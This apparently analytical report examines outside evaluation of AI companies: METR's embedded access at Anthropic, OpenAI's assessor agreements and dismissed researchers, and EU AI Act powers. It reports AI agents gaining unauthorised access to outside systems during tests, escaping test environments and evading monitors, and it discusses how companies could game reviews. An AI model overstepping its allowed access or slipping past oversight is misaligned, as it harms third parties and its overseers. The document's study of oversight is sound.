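On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

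Anthropic then searched far more widely, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). An automated first pass over some 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic traced all four to a configuration error by a partner that built the tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was online.

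Anthropic's staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, because they had to assemble a complete set of records for somebody else. Preparing for an inspection can teach a company about itself before the inspector reads anything. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the outside researchers' questions about missing data led to a much larger set of transcripts.

The fourth incident also matters for the March review. METR had said that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. By then an early version of the model had already broken into a real system, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew. The break-in happened in testing rather than public use, and the configuration error makes it weak evidence of bad intent. Still, the absence of known incidents offers little reassurance if the company's searches can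 miss a case for seven months.

Anthropic signed an agreement in September for METR to investigate the incidents. METR had not published results by early November.

### The October terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic said that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions.

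Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. The accounts in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, based on Reuters, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, based on TechCrunch, give these terms:

- Equipment and office. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space.
- Systems. They can use internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
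- Staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- Publication. METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Redaction. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrowly defined categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (the internal design of a model).
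- Disputes. METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say publicly whether it agrees, without revealing the information itself.

NDTV reports that METR cannot see customer data, privileged information or architecture at all, while UA.News reports that METR cannot publish them. Both may be partly right. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic withholds architecture by default but sometimes shares it. Boero also reports that the six evaluators work under binding agreements and are walled off from the rest of METR.

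This gives METR a real right to publish, which is much more than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI, where the company could redact almost any non-public information. It also covers "practices", so the six can in principle examine how Anthropic handles a warning as well as what its models do.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known member |
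|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic argues that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. That is partly reasonable, but it means Anthropic decides which evaluators get more access. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be agreeable, so capture could begin without anyone intending it.

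Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for such work.

### What METR has published since

METR has published three more documents about Anthropic since the announcement, all based on work done under older terms. By early November, its public list of updates contained nothing from the six embedded staff, so outsiders have not yet seen how the October terms work in practice.

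*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up the review as questioning Anthropic's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

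The other two documents came out on 5 November and attracted much more attention. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

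This estimate rests partly on models that Anthropic had not released, so no outsider could have made it from public information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, trained between July and October. Employees using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably a poor measure of real output, but it is useful to know that staff believe it.

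METR also found that Anthropic's public August report was more definite than the private version about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public report said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

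The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' work, and it seemed to her that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR was an invited reviewer, but it used an auditor's technique, comparing the company's private and public documents, and published an unwelcome result.

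The review's weakness was that readers could not check much of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence that the team could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

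Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument, and it would be a good one even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence it covers.

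The report might have been different under the October terms, because an explanation of why research is speeding up does not obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or model architecture. Either Anthropic's categories are broader than they appear, or the embedded team will be able to publish the kind of material that Anthropic removed in November. Readers should be able to tell which from the team's first report.

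### Could Anthropic game the review?

When METR published its first review in October 2025, it said that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that its own practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. The October 2026 terms fix part of this problem.

The largest improvement is that METR's staff can look for things themselves. In the invented example of the sandbox escapes, a reviewer working from a list of questions would probably never have learned of the fifteenth case. A reviewer with a login and a desk at the company might find messages about it in a search or hear about it over lunch. To hide it, managers would have to keep it from their own risk staff too, or get many people to give the same false account. The ban on vetoes also helps, because there is less reason to steer a review toward a good result if a bad one will come out anyway.

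Other kinds of gaming remain possible. METR has the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, so anything the company conceals from those teams is probably hidden from METR too. Anthropic owns the laptops, internal tools and logs. METR has no power to compel cooperation, and the announced terms don't give it independent copies of the records or a way to penalize false answers. This looks like a strong second-level review, with some features of the third level, on Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale.

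Staff contact also has a weakness, because encouraging people to talk does not protect someone whose manager would prefer they stay silent. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. NDTV reports that request but does not list private interviews among the terms Anthropic agreed to.

There is little sign that Anthropic has tried to mislead METR. The company gave METR the private report that made its public wording look too confident, and it did not stop METR from saying so. METR has reviewed five of Anthropic's risk arguments and accepted the overall conclusion every time, often while criticising the reasoning. The risk may have been low each time, but METR has never told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, and both sides would be under far more pressure if it did.

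### Six people and a voluntary host

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that reviewers with the same access as employees would face the same volume of documents, and that a small team would spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell thought this comparison weakened its case, because banks get whole teams that draw on decades of established procedure. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted alongside him, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

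Krell is right about the volume. Six people each reading 200 transcripts a day would need about 30 years to get through the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged. Even a random sample of a million transcripts from the full 481 million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four known incidents, assuming each sat in a single transcript. The team will have to let AI do most of the reading, as the investigators at OpenAI did, and accept some of the same errors.

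Reviewers can answer many important questions without reading everything. Two and a half people found the gap between "less than two" and "roughly two". One person found real weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Six people can probably learn who receives an alert, whether a promised fix is in place and why a team overrode a warning, but they cannot certify that nothing else went wrong.

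Anthropic's freedom to end the arrangement is a deeper problem than the headcount. The company invited METR in, and no law requires it to let METR stay. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's account of the four-company pilot supports her, since METR gave up some unflattering claims and some disputes over redactions even though nobody had threatened to end its access.

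A company could leave the spring pilot without anyone knowing, but ending this arrangement would be conspicuous because Anthropic has publicly announced METR's presence and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Expelling six evaluators just before a critical report would invite suspicion that Anthropic was hiding something. Anthropic could more easily restrict their access by moving sensitive discussions elsewhere or answering more slowly. METR has promised to describe the limits on its access in its reports, which would reveal such restrictions if the team noticed them.

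## OpenAI's outside assessors and the dismissal of three researchers

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the AI field, and Anthropic had already made a similar promise. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, at least two of whom had worked on the investigation of the attack. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four outside organisations. All four agreements are for inspections by invitation, and OpenAI, as host, limited them considerably.

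Outsiders had tested OpenAI's models for years, but mostly close to release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI described giving testers early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through training) and the versions it was about to launch. Apollo Research, one of those testers, later argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss the risks of internal use, and that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has. Seven weeks after Apollo published this, OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement than Apollo had called for.

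### Four agreements

Apollo tests models for scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of them. The other three assessors are METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate job for each of the four. The table also draws on terms the assessors published themselves.

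| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | No length announced | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
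| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | No length announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

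Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for some of its outputs. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend.

METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehavior. thezvi reports that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 losses of control to California, so a review of one run could easily miss most of what an outsider would want to know. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

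Transluce has been the most open about its terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the devices. OpenAI had to approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This safeguard is useful and easy to adopt, because the public will find out about any request OpenAI refuses. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report without redactions.

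Goodfire's job is different enough that "assessor" may be the wrong word. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems, and thezvi thought the job looked much like contract work. The work could still do a lot of good.

### Approved staff

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Apollo may suggest names, but OpenAI chooses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must go on the record. Other employees can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them.

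A list has legitimate uses. It keeps assessors away from staff who work on unrelated secrets, and companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry information to rivals, since METR also works inside Anthropic. But the list works worst for an employee with something awkward to report. In the invented example of the sandbox escapes, an engineer who knew about the fifteenth case would have to be on the list already or let the company know about the conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

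Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx valued interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

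### Attestation

Apollo also cannot freely publish what approved employees tell it. It may use the information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team stopped logging a certain kind of escape in the spring. Apollo could look for confirmation in the monitoring records, but OpenAI supplies those records, and they would lack the relevant entries. Otherwise, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI agreed, the public would have the company's formal commitment to the fact, which is better than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that Apollo had been unable to publish something, but probably not what it was.

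This rule also makes some sense, because staff can be wrong or repeat rumors, and any careful reviewer would look for a second source. But the reviewer would normally decide when the evidence was good enough, whereas here OpenAI decides unless Apollo finds proof elsewhere. The request could also expose the engineer, because OpenAI would see the claim and might know that only three or four people could have made it.

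### Redaction

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request cuts just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

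The terms were weaker in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI to try out embedded evaluation, separately from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI gave them access to code, documentation and some technical staff, but escorted them on site and kept their devices on the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses, and the public got a broad summary. CNA reported in October that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

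Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers that something is missing, but they face broader redactions than METR does at Anthropic, which can cut only narrowly defined categories. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which could be a serious restriction. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous tendency in a model like that, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

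### Was this employee-like access?

Transluce itself said that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. An employee who worked on alignment would have Slack, could ask a colleague a question without prior approval, and would normally stay longer than six weeks.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, who was also dismissed, described outside reviewers haggling with OpenAI over small improvements to their access in the week he left. He had asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already committed publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor or have the final say on much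 of what they examine.

thezvi welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but complained that none of the four checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Hugging Face investigation had the same gap. This is a little harsh on Transluce and METR, because OpenAI's alignment tests and monitors are themselves safety practices. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. That would be much closer to a review of the organisation, if it goes ahead.

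OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The point about standards is mostly fair, and Anthropic has acknowledged the same problem, but some guidance exists. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for minimum operating conditions, and METR had suggested in October that evaluators should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of an employee studying similar questions. The critics were also measuring OpenAI against Altman's own phrase, which is clear without an industry standard. The reply about deeper access is harder to judge this early.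 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing this as only a first phase, and four more modest agreements may be a sensible way to start. But OpenAI linked them to its voluntary commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's promise.

### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as writing that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give. He added that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for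 more.

Apollo had agreed to assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

One training run could provide good evidence on the first claim, perhaps some on the fourth, and almost none on the third. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

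The dispute may be partly about timing. The November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and specified access only for the first, so OpenAI could still provide the rest. According to Infobae, neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Meinke's complaint will look premature if OpenAI gives Apollo records of internal use in the second stage. Otherwise, Apollo will have worked for four months on a question it could not answer.

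Meinke could complain publicly because Apollo had insisted on the right to discuss its limits. Chen said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Apollo still needs OpenAI's approval for further access, and speaking up may make that approval harder to get.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, while it was finalising contracts with the assessors. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehavior. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

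The three researchers each said they were given a different reason. Korbak was told in person that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he was not told which messages were at issue and received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email inbox. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question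 the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had notified an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email. They also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

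On 1 October, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After the letter appeared, OpenAI said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything the letter described. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went further than their work with an outside evaluator. It also denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, said it would forgive mistakes made in good faith, and agreed with the letter's recommendations, including to keep working with outside assessors.

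Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR could still send it a document he had no permission to share, and a company with a genuine complaint about that document might also be glad to lose a persistent critic. OpenAI has not publicly identified any document, message or date, so its account cannot be checked. It may have good legal and personal reasons for this, and it said that it generally keeps such matters private. The researchers have shown no direct evidence of a hidden motive. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathised with them but accepted that OpenAI's first description could fit anything from a pretext to misconduct that left the company no choice. METR declined to comment, but its silence reveals little because it depends on OpenAI for access.

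### Will staff still talk?

Inspectors depend on what staff volunteer, because they cannot compel answers and documents leave a lot out. During the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI employees volunteered remarks about earlier message boards. Under Apollo's current terms, METR and Redwood would have needed OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before publishing those remarks.

A technical contact such as Korbak matters even more, because reviewers depend on that person to tell them which records exist and which are missing from what they received. Whoever takes over the role now has a strong reason to answer only the questions asked. That is true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him, since his colleagues don't know what he did wrong and so can't tell how to avoid it. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no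 one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The November rules partly meet that request by letting employees on Apollo's list know that the conversation is allowed, but they also give employees who are not on it a clear reason to stay away.

It is unknown whether the dismissals have silenced anyone. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The researchers were in a position to hear about this, but they are also parties to the dispute. According to thezvi, people still at OpenAI had not commented publicly. They might have been afraid, following legal advice, or satisfied with the company's explanation. Nobody has published a survey of employees or a count of how often employees contacted outside reviewers before and after October.

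The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with outside assessors, and METR in particular. That did not happen, at least in the form they gave it, as OpenAI signed with METR and three other assessors within seven weeks. The assessors could now provide better evidence about the researchers' other fears if their reports state how many employees they asked to interview, how many declined and whether a manager was present.

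### Legal protection

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. OpenAI was free to ignore the letter, so an employee who wanted enforceable protection would have to rely mainly on California law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees for reporting serious dangers or violations of the act. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who reports a danger must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a "catastrophic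 risk", which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who was eligible.

The three researchers could reasonably argue that they belonged to the covered group, since they worked on safety. Whom they told would be a harder problem. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but METR is none of these. Korbak's warnings to his own managers about monitoring might qualify if he could show that he reasonably believed the danger was large enough for the act to apply. If he proved that the warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear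 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. It would also have to explain the dismissal in court, which it has declined to do publicly.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in general and does not require a catastrophe. It protects people who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. Private evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. It also might not cover a warning that a model's reasoning was becoming harder to read, because such a change may not be illegal. An engineer who reported an illegal cover-up to the attorney general could therefore rely on the statute, but one who reported it to Apollo would have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

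## European compulsory powers and the Grok investigations

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the EU's executive, the European Commission, can demand information and access whether or not the developer agrees. By contrast, Anthropic can end METR's stay, and OpenAI decides what Apollo sees next. The Commission works through its AI Office, and its powers cover providers of "general-purpose AI models", such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task.

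The companies' duties under this part of the act began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, its powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. So far it has publicly used only the mildest of those powers. The best evidence of how compulsory powers work when a company contests them comes from investigations of the chatbot Grok under other laws.

### The powers in the AI Act

| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
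|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Yes, since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include source code | None |
| 93 | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can request the documentation that the act already requires companies to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, requires each request to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. A developer that answered with blog posts and redacted messages, as California says OpenAI did when subpoenaed, would probably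 breach these terms.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions source code but gives few other details about access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that access may include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

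On paper, this goes further than METR's access at Anthropic, where Anthropic owns the laptops and the logs. A company would also find it harder to game an evaluation if it could not see what the evaluators were testing. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the draft gave the Commission "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate access". The final version requires access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, but it still covers weights, source code and infrastructure.

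When it chooses experts, the Commission must judge whether they are independent, taking into account any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have agreements with developers, so the evaluators who know these companies best may find it hardest to show that they are independent.

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention entering offices or questioning staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office has those powers over some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. The Office might therefore be able to question OpenAI's engineers about ChatGPT but not about an internal research model. That would be a serious gap in a review of safety practices, since OpenAI's staff told METR and Redwood things that were not in the transcripts.

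Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to meet its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, and it can take the model off the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 93* page also describes a less severe outcome: the company offers commitments during talks, and the Commission makes them binding and closes the matter. OpenAI's promises after the Hugging Face attack were not binding in this way. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings for a fine, if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

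The European Commission can fine AI developers for obstruction as well as for unsafe conduct. According to its *Article 101* page, it can fine a company for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure, so a developer could be fined for obstructing a review of a model that turned out to be safe. Before any fine, the company sees the preliminary findings and gets at least 21 days to answer them, in no more than 50 pages. It can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, although the court may also increase it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years, so a company is unlikely to avoid a fine just by stalling.

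### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which may be when the news came out.

More than 30 companies received requests, most of which seem to have been about copyright. The others concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

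The investigation immediately prompted a legal dispute. Some lawyers argue that the act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the act, believe that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development at all.

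If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no authority to ask about the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even if the official is right, the Commission would have to wait until something got out, and it could not investigate near misses that stayed inside a company's systems.

It is also unclear what the requests have produced. The Commission says the act has already forced companies to hand over information, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, declined to give details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

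AFP puts the AI Office's staff at about 125. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, but it also needs access to models. Following US export control orders, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and the power to fine Anthropic is of little use if the US government is the obstacle.

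### The Code of Practice

Companies can also cooperate under the same law. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts to help companies meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with the last meant for developers of the most advanced models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories.

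Signing the code does not exempt a company from the act, and a company that doesn't sign can show that it complies in other ways. The European Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also have a ready-made basis for what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office discusses a provider's risk assessments and suggests improvements. The Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where the talks are not enough.

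These dialogues are close to inspection, and the first copyright requests suggest how the Commission moves beyond them. According to Mondaq, those requests went to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Cooperation does not seem to protect companies from investigation, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before the Commission began investigating them.

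### Grok and the Digital Services Act

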